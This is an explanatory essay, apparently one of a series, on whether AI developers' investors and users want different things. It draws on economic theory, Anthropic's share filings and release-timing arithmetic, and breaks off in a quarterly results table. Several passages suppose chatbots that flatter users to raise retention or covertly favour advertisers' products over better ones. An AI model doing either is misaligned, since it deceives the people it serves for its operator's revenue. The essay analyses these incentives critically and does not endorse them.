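# Investors, users and AI releases: whether their interests diverge and how commercial pressure shapes which capabilities are released

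## Who pays for AI models, who uses them and what it means for their interests to diverge

Companies that develop large AI models raise money from investors, sell access to some customers and give access away to a much larger number of people. The best-known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and have taken very large sums from investors who expect a return. People disagree about whether the work that earns this return is the same work that helps users. The answer affects which skills the companies improve, how their models behave, and when and to whom they release them.

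Customers can use AI models for very different purposes. A person might use the free version of ChatGPT to redraft a letter to a landlord. Writing makes up 21.4% of consumer ChatGPT requests, according to OpenAI data reported in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026). This person pays nothing, and OpenAI bears the cost of every draft. A software firm, by contrast, might have engineers who leave AI agents running all day to write and test code. The firm pays for the text that the agents read and produce, so a model that can take on one more kind of programming job may raise both the firm's output and its bill. Better debugging would mainly benefit the firm, while a more tactful model would help the letter writer much more than the firm.

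### Investors, payers and users

Here, a user is anyone who works or talks with a model, whether or not they pay, and a payer is whoever gets the bill. OpenAI has several kinds of payer. Its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) describes advertising as one pillar of the company's business, alongside consumer subscriptions, products for companies and usage-based sales to software developers. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) lists four plans for individuals, Free, Go, Plus and Pro. In early December 2026 OpenAI told reporters that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying ones, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's. About one user in twelve pays. Anthropic has fewer users and depends much more on companies. eMarketer's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite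 for enterprise AI* attributes 80% of Anthropic's business to enterprise clients and forecasts that 5.4% of US internet users will use Claude weekly in 2026, against 30% for ChatGPT.

At work, the person who uses an AI model is usually not the one who pays for it. The software developer and blogger Willison (2026) repeats a story an AI consultant told the news site Axios about a client that spent half a billion dollars in one month because it had set no limits on its employees' use of Claude. The story is anonymous and third-hand, but it is common for employees to use a model while someone else pays the bill. Advertising separates the two roles further, since advertisers pay for users' attention and don't need to use the model themselves.

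Investors are a mixed group too. Those in Anthropic's $65 billion round of May 2026 included venture capital firms such as Sequoia, asset managers such as Fidelity and T. Rowe Price, and the memory chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix (Anthropic, 2026). Most of the money in OpenAI's $122 billion round that spring came from Amazon, the chip designer Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Of Amazon's $50 billion, $35 billion depends on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone. Venture and investment funds such as Andreessen Horowitz, MGX and TPG also joined the round, according to the trade publication Converge Digest.

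A supplier that also owns shares in an AI developer can gain from both the developer's profits and its spending on chips and data centres. It may therefore welcome growth that a pure shareholder would think too expensive. Amazon and Google both supply Anthropic and own shares in it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) takes its figures for their stakes from papers that Anthropic filed before listing its shares. Both companies rent computing capacity to Anthropic and resell Claude through their cloud marketplaces, and Google also sells a rival model, Gemini. Anthropic writes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors."

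Members of the public can now be investors too. Anthropic held its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares on a stock exchange, in November 2026. It reserved up to 20% of the shares for private individuals, as Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*. In *Anthropic makes stock market debut*, Revell (2026) expected index funds and workplace pension plans to spread ownership further. The letter writer may come to own a small stake in an AI developer through a pension, but it will seldom be large enough to change what they want from a chatbot.

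Staff can have a very large financial stake in an AI company. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026. Employees held some 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average price of $2.91, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026), and the IPO price was $83. The people who train the models and prepare them for release are therefore investors too, and most of them are presumably heavy users of Claude. Investors do not always get a vote. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, provides for a class of voting shares for the public and another class, generally without votes, held mainly by "strategic business partners".

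Users' interests also conflict with one another. Computing capacity is limited, so a chip running the software firm's agents cannot serve free chats at the same time. A security engineer may want a model that is good at finding security holes, while a hospital that runs old software may prefer that nobody has one. Employers and employees can differ over the same licence. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* mentions companies that are reconsidering their AI spending and looking at cheaper models, which may not be the ones their staff would choose. It is therefore necessary to specify which users are meant when describing what "users" want. People who neither use nor pay for AI models can also be harmed by a release, for instance when a criminal uses a model against them, but sales do not reflect their preferences.

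### A test for diverging interests

One way to test whether users' interests diverge from a company's is to ask whether well-informed users would choose something other than what would most benefit the company financially. Users' annoyance with a product is not enough to show that their interests diverge.

Well-informed users are those who know what the model does, including effects that appear only after months of use, and what the alternatives cost. They choose among options that the company could afford to keep offering. Without that condition, any price would count as a divergence, because users would always prefer to get the best model for free. The company's financial interest is the option that adds most to its value for shareholders, which can depend on the period considered. A chatbot that flatters people might bring more visits this quarter but lose their trust within two years.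 An investor who plans to sell soon would then recommend a different option from one who plans to hold for a decade.

Suppose an AI company can either fund a generous free service with advertisements or drop the advertisements and limit free users to a few questions a day. Many well-informed free users would choose the advertisements, so their interests would not diverge from investors' on whether to have them. The same users would not choose a chatbot that quietly recommends an advertiser's product over a better one. If such recommendations earned the company more, users' and investors' interests would diverge.

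Investors' and users' interests can diverge without affecting what a company releases, because the company may decline to do what would make the most money. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh other interests alongside shareholders' returns. A company may also release something poor by mistake, or because nobody knows how to build it better. To show that commercial pressure shaped a decision, one must show that interests differed and that the company chose the more profitable option because it was more profitable.

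The interests of investors and users could diverge in four areas. The first is the choice of skills to improve, since a developer can put its researchers and computing time into programming, tutoring or languages with few paying speakers. The second is the model's manner, such as how readily it agrees with people, how long it keeps them talking and whether it admits to being unsure. The third is access, which covers what each group of users pays, how much they can use the model and which version they get. The fourth is the timing of a release and its safeguards, meaning the filters and restrictions that block or redirect dangerous requests. A company could serve its users well in one area and badly in another, so evidence about flattery, for example, can't be used to draw conclusions about prices.

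### From training to release

Developers make these choices at different stages of building a model. They first train a neural network on a vast amount of text and other data to produce a base model. Interconnects' *Transparency and (shifting) priority stacks*, an essay by a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, describes today's base models as able to follow instructions and reason, though less robustly than the finished product. The next stage, post-training, produces much of a model's manner and a growing part of its skill. People or other models grade the model's answers, and the developer adjusts it to make answers like the better-graded ones more likely. A computer can grade some kinds of work, for example by running the model's code to see whether it passes its tests. Such checks can be repeated millions of times at little expense, but no comparable check exists for whether a letter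 is tactful.

The developer then tests the model's abilities and dangers and adds safeguards. Interconnects notes that most chatbots have small models alongside them that monitor requests and answers for rule violations. Next, the developer decides whether, when, to whom and with what restrictions to release the model. Release can be partial, as with structured access, where only people the developer has screened can use the model, in a secure setting. Interconnects cites work by Irene Solaiman and colleagues that distinguishes a model's release from practical access to it, which also takes money, technical skill and, for many people, a model that works in their language. The developer can also keep changing a model after release, sometimes with very little public explanation.

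Users reach the finished model through apps, APIs and agentic products. Someone redrafting a letter uses an app. Software companies often use an API, an interface through which their own programs call the model, and they usually pay by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. According to the research firm Sacra, developers can use Anthropic's API to build Claude into their own products and define tools for it to call. An agentic product lets the model use such tools to carry out a task of many steps. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, works in a programmer's terminal or editor and can take on delegated work across a large body of code, which uses far more text than redrafting one letter.

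Training and use also cost money at different times. The company must cover the large expense of training before anyone has paid for the model. Inference, which is running the trained model to answer requests, costs money every time. Suppose training costs $1 billion and each answer costs one cent to produce. Spread over 10 billion answers, training adds ten cents to the cost of each; over 100 billion, it adds only one cent. Once a model exists, its developer therefore has good reason to sell it widely, provided each further answer brings in more than the cent it costs. A free answer brings in only what advertising earns or what the user may pay later. Because the company must pay for training first, it has to persuade investors to fund it before it can serve any users.

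AI companies often report run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year. Anthropic multiplies its last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and its monthly subscription income by 12, then adds the two, according to a Reuters Breakingviews passage quoted by Willison (2026). In May 2026 the result passed $47 billion, but Anthropic had earned far less than that. Its revenue was $4.8 billion in the first quarter, according to Kwok, in *Anthropic’s turbo-growth is only half the AI story*, and a little over $11.5 billion in the second, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue run rate tops $65bn*. Together these match the $16.3 billion that Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. The run-rate of a company growing this fast will be well above what it has taken in so far, because it projects the latest sales over a full year.

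### Two starting positions

On one view, an AI company can profit only by giving people what they want. Subscribers can cancel, and a firm that calls a model through an API can often switch to a competitor's fairly easily. When Anthropic announced its May funding, its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, said that customers find Claude increasingly indispensable, that staff work to make its tools more helpful, and that the money will go towards serving demand. People who hold this view can also explain the attention to programming. They can argue that high spending on coding agents is a sign that the agents are useful, and that the income pays for general improvements that also reach people who use the models to write letters.

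The opposing view is that companies profit from what they can bill for, measure or turn into a habit, and that this only partly overlaps with what is good for people. A coding agent generates charges with every step. Researchers can aim for a higher test score, and qualities without a score may fall behind. A chatbot that people return to every day looks like a success whether or not it does them good. Interconnects took this view of an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It interpreted the company's vague announcement to mean that user retention had improved while general abilities had hardly changed. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* predicts that economics, not functionality, will drive innovation after the share sale. Both are opinions, and both could be right without anyone at the companies acting in bad faith.

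The two camps agree that companies follow revenue, but they disagree about how closely revenue tracks the good of users. That probably depends on whether users can judge what they are getting, whether they can leave, and whether the person who judges the product also pays for it. Economists have modeled these conditions formally. The software firm is fairly well placed because it can see whether the code runs, while someone who asks a chatbot for marriage advice may never find out whether the advice was good. The first view is quite possibly right about the firm and the second about the person seeking advice.

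Several kinds of evidence can help show whether investors' and users' interests diverge and how commercial pressure shapes releases. Economic theory can establish when interests would diverge, but not whether they have. Company accounts identify the most important payers, and researchers can compare records of use with records of which skills improved. Experiments come closest to isolating a cause, because researchers can train copies of one model towards different rewards and compare the results, though usually on models smaller than those on sale. Histories of particular releases cover real decisions, but the effects of money, rivalry, caution and error are hard to separate. Charters and safety policies set out who has the power to stop a release. Share prices, surveys and testimony give some idea of what investors, users and staff want, or at least of what they will pay for or say.

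## Economic theory: when profit serves users and when it does not

Economists have worked out how profit relates to users' interests when buyers can't judge a product, can't switch to another or don't pay for it themselves, and when its use harms other people. Most of this work long predates commercial chatbots, but several of these problems arise at once for AI companies.

### Quality for the marginal user

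Spence (1975), in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, studied how good a monopolist will make its product. In his model, one company sells one product at one price, and buyers know its quality before they pay. The marginal user is the person who thinks the product is only just worth that price. If the price rises but the product doesn't change, this person leaves and most others stay. The company therefore can't tell from the price how much those who would stay value better quality.

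Tirole sets out the argument in symbols in a textbook on industrial organisation. Let P(q, s) be the price at which exactly q people buy a product of quality s, and let C(q, s) be the cost of supplying them. Pₛ is the change in that price when quality rises by one unit, and Cₛ is the change in cost. If we rank buyers from the keenest to the least keen, Pₛ(x, s) is what buyer number x would pay for one more unit of quality. The company earns most at the quality where

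q · Pₛ(q, s) = Cₛ(q, s).

The left side is the extra revenue from an improvement. The company can raise its price by what the marginal user would pay for the improvement, and it collects the increase from all q buyers. The quality that creates the most value after costs satisfies a different equation, which adds up what every buyer would pay:

∫₀^q Pₛ(x, s) dx = Cₛ(q, s).

For a given number of buyers, the company therefore supplies too little quality when the average buyer values an improvement more than the marginal one does:

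(1/q) ∫₀^q Pₛ(x, s) dx > Pₛ(q, s).

It supplies too much when the inequality runs the other way.

Suppose 100 people subscribe to a service, and an improvement would cost $300 a month. The marginal subscriber, the one closest to cancelling, would pay $1 more for it, and the average subscriber $5 more. The company can raise its price by only $1 without losing anyone. That would bring in $100, so it doesn't make the improvement, even though subscribers value it at $500 in total. If the marginal subscriber would instead pay $5 more and the average subscriber $1 more, the company makes the improvement, raises its price by $5 and collects $500 for something subscribers value at only $100. Most of them are then worse off, although they may still find the service worth having.

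Tirole notes that the comparison holds the number of buyers fixed, but a monopolist usually also sells to fewer people than would be best. One can't tell the direction of the overall bias without knowing more about buyers' tastes and the company's costs.

An AI company has more reason to please its marginal users, the people who might join or leave, than subscribers who will stay anyway. People deciding whether to subscribe may care about an impressive new feature, while long-standing subscribers may mostly want the model to stop changing. If the marginal users are programmers who compare models every week, the company has reason to put more resources into programming than its average subscriber would like.

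Competition changes which users are marginal, because even a contented subscriber can leave when a rival offers something similar. The company then has to take that subscriber's tastes into account. Competition helps less when users find it hard to switch, such as someone with years of saved conversations or a firm that has built its software around one company's API. It also does little for free users from whom no company expects to earn anything, because the company saves the cost of answering them if they leave.

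### Writing or coding: a worked example

In Spence's model all buyers pay the same price, but most people who use a chatbot pay nothing, so revenue can differ much more from the value users receive. Suppose a company has the staff and computing power to make only one of two improvements to its model, and both would cost the same.

Suppose better writing is worth $10 a month to each of 900 users, or $9,000 in total. Nearly all of them stay on the free version. Only nine, who already valued the $20 plan at between $10 and $20, subscribe because of the improvement, so better writing brings in $180 a month. Better coding is worth $150 a month to each of 20 developers, or $3,000 in total, and they each pay $100 a month for it, which brings in $2,000.

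| Improvement | Who benefits | Monthly value to them, before payment | Extra monthly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better writing | 900 users | $9,000 | $180 |
| Better coding, worth $150 each | 20 developers | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| Better coding, worth $600 each | 20 developers | $12,000 | $2,000 |

Investors gain eleven times as much from coding as from writing, but writing would give users as a whole three times as much value. Their interests diverge, and the company can choose coding, the worse option for users, without deceiving or overcharging anyone.

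In the last row of the table, the only change is that better coding is worth $600 a month to each developer, who still pays $100. The company makes the same choice as before, but now that choice also creates the most value. The 900 writers still get nothing, and they would still vote for better writing however well informed they were. The company's decision is therefore a good one if judged by total gains across people, but not if judged by whether it served most users. The company earns $2,000 from coding in both cases, so no one can tell from its revenue whether its choice creates the most value.

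Small changes to the example can align the company's interests with those of its users. If the company could charge each writer $3 for the improvement, it would collect $2,700 and choose writing. It would also choose writing if the improvement raised advertising income by a little over $2 a month per writer. Work on coding might also make the model better at writing. If this spillover were worth just under $7 a month to each of the 900 writers, the coding project would create as much value as the writing project. People who say that income from programmers pays for everyone's progress are, in effect, claiming that the spillover is large.

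The most direct of these remedies is price discrimination, which means charging different people different prices. Zhang (2012) gives a simple example in *201 Notes*. Suppose the most each person would pay for a service is spread evenly between nothing and $40, and serving them costs nothing. A company that must set one price charges $20, and half of them buy. If it can identify the people who would pay less than $20, it charges them $10. Another quarter of the population then buys, and nobody pays more than before.

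Companies seldom know how much each customer would pay, so they offer several versions and let customers choose. Mussa and Rosen (1978), in *Monopoly and Product Quality*, modeled a monopolist that does this and showed that it has reason to make the cheaper versions worse than it otherwise would, so that people who would pay more don't choose them. Suppose a programmer would pay $200 for the top plan and $60 for a basic plan that costs $20. The basic plan leaves the programmer $40 better off, so the company can charge at most $160 for the top one. Now suppose the company puts tight limits on the basic plan, which makes it worth only $30 to the programmer, and cuts its price to $15. The company can then charge $185 for the top plan. It gains $25 from each programmer and loses $5 from each basic subscriber. A free or cheap plan may therefore have tight limits because computing is expensive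 or because the limits protect the price of a more expensive plan, and users can't tell which from the limits alone.

Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025), in *The Economics of Large Language Models*, apply this kind of analysis to a single seller of AI models whose customers differ in their tasks and in how much they lose from errors. The seller profits most from a menu of plans that combine a fixed fee with a usage charge, and it earns higher margins on heavier users. Makimattila (2025), in a model that isn't specific to AI, considers a regulator who cares most about people with little to spend. The regulator's best policy includes requiring the company to offer an affordable basic version while leaving it free to design its premium ones.

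### When advertisers pay

Advertising can make a user who never pays valuable to a company. Rochet and Tirole (2003), in *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets*, analysed businesses that need two groups of customers, such as card networks, which need both shoppers and shops. They list newspapers, free television and internet portals among the businesses that treat their audience as a loss leader and make their money from advertisers.

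Their basic model covers a platform that earns a fee from each side whenever the two sides interact. With users' price pᵁ, advertisers' price pᴬ and a cost of c per interaction, its profit is

(pᵁ + pᴬ − c) · Dᵁ(pᵁ) · Dᴬ(pᴬ),

where the D terms are the shares of each group willing to take part at that price. The company can keep the total price the same and move part of it from one side to the other. If an extra cent for users would lose 10% of interactions and an extra cent for advertisers only 2%, it gains by charging users a cent less and advertisers a cent more. It goes on doing so until an extra cent on either side would lose the same number of interactions. The users' price may by then be zero or even negative.

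A free service therefore doesn't prove that a company is exploiting its users. Rochet and Tirole also work out the prices a planner would set to do the most good while covering costs, and these needn't split the cost evenly either. The planner considers the average benefit each side brings to the other, which the profit-seeking monopolist leaves out. The platform in their basic model chooses only prices, so the model can explain why advertisers pay but not how many advertisements users will see or whether advertisers will influence the answers.

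*A Price Theory of Multi-sided Platforms* (Weyl, 2010) connects this work with Spence's. A platform that maximises profit takes account of what marginal users gain from the other side and ignores what other users gain. Tan and Wright (2018) later found that Weyl had misstated the key formulas. The formulas describe the platform's incentive to change a price slightly, which can be very different from the total gap between the profit-maximising price and the socially best one.

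Zhang's notes use a newspaper to show how the distortion affects advertising. Educated readers get more out of the paper but also dislike advertisements more. If the paper has a positive price, the readers closest to giving it up are the least educated, who mind advertisements least. The publisher responds to them and prints more advertising than the average reader would want. If the publisher in effect pays people to take the paper, the most educated readers are the closest to giving it up, and the publisher prints too little advertising. A chatbot company might likewise show more or fewer advertisements than its users would choose, depending on which users are about to leave.

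Some marginal users are also worth more to advertisers than others, and Veiga and Weyl show that a platform will favour features that attract them. A chatbot that depends on advertising would have more reason to improve its shopping advice than its help with grief, even if equal numbers of people wanted each.

Users can protect themselves by using several chatbots. According to Rochet and Tirole, when people on one side of a market use several platforms, the platforms compete harder on price for the other side. Advertisers who can reach the same person through two chatbots can skip the more expensive one. This limits what a company can earn from users' attention, but also reduces the money available to fund free answers.

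The more serious worry is that a company might sell influence over the answers themselves. Users may not notice, so they cannot compare products on this point before choosing one. Tirole's textbook discusses goods whose quality people learn only after buying them, and gives repeat purchases as sellers' main incentive to keep quality up. *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989) summarises the best-known version of this argument, by Klein and Leffler. In their model, prices stay above the cost of supplying one more unit, and sellers maintain quality to keep earning that margin.

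Suppose a subscriber brings in $5 a month after costs and would otherwise stay for two years, or $120 in total. A biased recommendation that earns the company $2 loses money on average if the chance that the subscriber will notice and leave is more than about 1.7%. A free user who brings in 50 cents a month is worth only $12 over the same period, so the bias is profitable unless that chance is above about 17%. Reputation therefore protects users best when they are profitable and can tell that something is wrong. This partly weakens the argument that competition serves users, because a price war that benefits subscribers in the short run leaves the company with less to lose when one of them leaves.

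### Effort goes to what employers measure

Even a company that wants to serve its users has to get its staff to do so. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study an employer whose worker has several tasks, some of them hard to measure. In their first example, paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores may make them work harder, but it may also lead them to neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't cover. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 giving pupils the answers to a state test to improve her own rating.

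In the model, the worker divides effort between tasks 1 and 2, and the employer can measure only task 1. The worker finds effort costly, dislikes uncertain pay and does some work even without a bonus. The best bonus for task 1 depends on

B₁ − B₂ · (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits to the employer of a little more effort on each task. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂, which comes from the worker's costs, is the amount of effort that each extra unit of work on task 1 takes away from task 2. Suppose an extra unit of task 1 is worth 10 to the employer and a unit of task 2 is worth 8. If each extra unit of task 1 takes away half a unit of task 2, the net benefit is 10 − 4 = 6, so a bonus for task 1 makes sense, though a smaller one than if it were the only task. If each extra unit takes away one and a half units, the net benefit is 10 − 12 = −2, and the employer should not reward task 1 at all, even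 if it can measure that task perfectly.

Their first formal result concerns a homeowner and a builder. The homeowner can check whether the builder finishes on time but cannot measure courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless without them. The builder can shift effort freely between finishing on time and the unmeasured work. Any bonus for punctuality would lead the builder to stop putting effort into the unmeasured work, so the best contract is a flat fee.

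An AI company can easily measure test scores, revenue and daily use, but not tact or sound personal advice. If managers promote researchers for raising the numbers, the theory predicts that the unmeasured qualities will suffer, even when every manager sincerely cares about them. Developers face a similar problem when they train a model on rewards that a computer can check. But the prediction assumes that measured and unmeasured work compete for effort. If they help each other, so that C₁₂ is negative, rewarding the measured work also improves the unmeasured work. One would expect this if learning to write code also teaches a model to reason carefully about other things.

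Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest that an employer who can separate the tasks should give the easily measured ones to one worker, with strong incentives, and the others to another worker on steadier pay. An AI company could have one team work on coding scores and another on the model's manner, and not judge the second by how often people use the product. This would keep the second team's attention on its own task, but managers would still have to decide how many people and chips each team gets.

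Workers can affect lasting assets, such as customers' goodwill. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why fast-food franchisees, who own their restaurants, keep at least 90% of their sales revenue, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically have no explicit bonus for sales or profit. Such a bonus might lead managers to neglect the restaurant's long-term value, which belongs to someone else. Similarly, a product manager with a bonus for this quarter's chatbot use could damage users' trust, which would hurt both users and long-term shareholders.

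### Managers, owners and shareholders who are also users

The people who run a company may also want different things from its owners. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, start with a manager who owns the whole business. If the manager spends a dollar of company money on a pleasant office, the manager bears the full cost. After selling 95% of the shares, the manager bears only five cents of it and so has reason to spend more. Outside investors expect this and pay less for the shares, so the manager gains by accepting audits or other limits. Jensen and Meckling define agency costs as the sum of what owners spend on monitoring, what managers spend on restricting their own conduct, and the loss that remains.

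Managers of an AI company who care about users can provide a more generous free service, or an extra month of safety tests, than shareholders would like. They can also spend shareholders' money on a prestigious research project that users don't need. Weak control by investors may therefore help or harm users, depending on what the managers want. Share options for staff, which Anthropic has granted on a large scale, bring employees' interests closer to those of shareholders but don't directly align shareholders with users.

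Jensen and Meckling also analyse debt. Suppose a company owes $10 billion and can choose between a safe plan that will make it worth $12 billion and a gamble with an even chance of $20 billion or nothing. The safe plan leaves shareholders with $2 billion. The gamble lowers the company's average value to $10 billion but leaves shareholders with $5 billion on average, because lenders bear most of the loss if it fails. Shareholders of a heavily indebted developer could likewise favour a riskier release than would be best for the company as a whole.

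The arguments above assume that shareholders want the highest possible share value, which Hart and Zingales (2017) dispute in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*. Milton Friedman held that companies should make money and let shareholders spend it on good causes. Hart and Zingales reply that this works only if shareholders can undo a harm as cheaply as the company can avoid it. In one of their examples, a shareholder worried about mass shootings would probably achieve more by having a retailer stop selling high-capacity gun magazines than by donating the dividends to a campaign for gun control.

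The argument applies to AI when a harm is hard to reverse. Suppose a chatbot feature adds $100 million to a company's value and does its users $300 million of harm. Someone who owns a millionth of the company would lose $100 if it dropped the feature. Many people would give up $100 to spare users $300 million of harm, especially if they used the chatbot themselves.

Hart and Zingales propose letting shareholders vote on such questions. They also identify a weakness, which they call amoral drift. A bidder who plans to bring back the profitable feature can offer a higher price for the company's shares. Each small shareholder accepts, knowing that one decision to sell will hardly affect the outcome. People who hold shares through a fund may have no say, because the fund's managers usually vote on their behalf.

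### The cost of waiting

A developer that has finished a model must decide how long to test it before release, and rivals make waiting expensive. In a June 2026 essay that Willison quotes, the policy analyst Dean Ball argued that developers recover much of a frontier model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink, so "every week of delay is eating into the narrow window" for doing so. The opening of the essay, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), shows that Ball was criticising restrictions imposed by the US government, rather than delays that companies had chosen. Ball also had a stake in the matter, having announced eight days earlier, in *That Untravell'd World* (2026), that he was about to join OpenAI.

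Suppose a company takes in $16.8 billion a quarter, and a new model would raise this by 10%. Delaying the model by a quarter would lose the company about $1.7 billion in revenue, or $130 million a week. It would lose less in profit, because it would also avoid the cost of serving the extra requests. If serving them would have cost 40 cents per dollar of revenue, the lost profit would be about $1 billion. If the company also lost 1% of its existing business to a rival during the delay, it would lose another $168 million in revenue every quarter until it won that business back.

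These figures are right only if the company never recovers the revenue it loses by waiting, which depends on what rivals do. Suppose the new model would bring in the extra $1.7 billion a quarter for two quarters, until a competitor matched it. If the competitor's release date is fixed, a one-quarter delay leaves the company with only one quarter of extra revenue. If the competitor has to wait as well, the company still gets both quarters, three months later. At a 10% annual cost of capital, receiving $3.4 billion a quarter late costs roughly $80 million, about a twentieth of the loss from waiting alone. A company could therefore sincerely support a rule that delayed everyone and still refuse to wait by itself.

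Users can lose from a delay too. Customers who would have paid $1.7 billion more for the new model presumably expected at least that much benefit from it, so they may agree with investors on timing. The interests of users and investors are more likely to diverge when tests could prevent a serious accident. Suppose a quarter of extra testing would cut the chance of such an accident by five percentage points. If the accident would cost the company $10 billion, testing saves it $500 million on average, and it does better to release the model. If the accident would cost everyone combined $100 billion, the same tests are worth $5 billion, so a company that had to pay for all the damage would have a much stronger reason to wait.

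Cheaper models limit how much a developer can charge while it has a lead. *Token Costs Threaten Frontier Lab Dominance*, from the investor newsletter Contrary Research, reports that in mid-2026 OpenAI's new GPT-5.6 Sol cost $30 per million output tokens and Anthropic's Fable 5 cost $50, while DeepSeek V4 Flash cost 28 cents. The DeepSeek model is open-weight, meaning its developer has published the trained parameters and anyone with suitable computers can run it. The price gap isn't pure profit, because the models differ in quality. But a customer will pay no more for a frontier model than the price of the cheaper one plus whatever the extra quality is worth to them. Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* reports that Meta, SpaceX and the Chinese company Moonshot all released cheaper competitors within eight days.

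Such competition is good for users who want low prices or an alternative to a chatbot they distrust. It also shortens the time in which a developer can charge a premium, so each week of testing costs more relative to what the model will earn. Even when competition aligns investors' and users' interests on price, it can therefore make them diverge on safety.

### Racing and safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models an extreme form of this conflict. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will cause no disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins without a disaster, where e measures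 how much the team minds losing.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and let the leader be ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). The follower prefers to cut safety when

s − Δ > s(1 − e), that is, when s > Δ/e.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of at most Δ/e. With a lead of 0.3 and e = 1, which means that losing is as bad as a disaster, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and a disaster follows 70% of the time. If the teams mind losing only half as much, safety rises to 0.6. Armstrong and colleagues also find that additional teams can increase the danger, and that the danger grows when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities.

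Commercial AI differs from this race because the company in second place still has customers, and a developer that is careless with one release can lose business later. Some buyers also pay for safety. A bank, for example, may refuse to use a model that leaks its data. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that customers, courts and regulators normally give companies reasons to make safe products, but that these reasons may be too weak for AI. Buyers may be unable to judge the risks, regulators may lag behind the technology, and much of the harm may fall on people who didn't buy the product.

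Each company might then prefer that all companies take more care, yet gain by taking less care itself. Askell and colleagues expect cooperation to be easier when companies trust one another, share the gains from cooperating and the losses from failing to, and have little to gain from cheating or to fear from being cheated. A company facing the $1.7 billion loss above has much to fear from being cheated. A reliable way to check that rivals were also waiting would reduce that fear, but a promise from them might not.

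Most of these models can show profit either serving users or failing them, depending on the numbers used. Spence's equation predicts too much investment in coding if programmers are the marginal users and value it more than the average user does, and too little if the marginal users value it less than average. In the worked example, coding creates more value than writing only if developers gain enough from it or if it improves writing enough. The cost of caution depends on how long a lead lasts and how many customers leave during a delay. Revenue alone can't measure the benefit to people who would have stayed anyway or who never pay.

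## Company accounts: where the money comes from and what it must repay

An AI developer's accounts show who its revenue comes from and how much it has promised to spend. Anthropic's are the most detailed, because it had to publish an S-1 before its share sale. Much less is known about OpenAI's, because it has not yet published one.

### Audited accounts, filings and leaks

Auditors who sign a company's annual accounts have compared samples of its records with the totals and found that the totals follow accounting rules. Readers can therefore be fairly confident that the sales took place in the year stated. An S-1 contains audited annual accounts, but also much that auditors haven't checked. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic's 2026 figures are unaudited. The company also chooses how to define some of its measures.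 The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) makes clear that the US Securities and Exchange Commission doesn't vouch for the document. But shareholders can sue over serious misstatements, so the company has a strong reason to get its figures right.

Leaked figures have no such protection, though they can be close to the official ones. Anthropic's first public filing, on 26 October 2026, gave figures only to the end of June. Two days later, Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) repeated leaked third-quarter figures from Bloomberg: revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted profit margin of 11%. Anthropic's amended filing of 2 November gave revenue of $16.96 billion and a margin of 15%. The leak was within 1% on revenue but understated adjusted profit by more than a quarter.

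Anthropic's run-rate revenue reached $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Its revenue for the full year was $4.6 billion, up from $386 million in 2024 and $41 million in 2023, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026).

### Anthropic's profits and its paper losses

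The table combines the third-quarter filing with the half-year totals in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026). First-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

| Anthropic in 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | −$1.7 billion | +$1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |
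| Operating margin | −35% | +8% | −3% |

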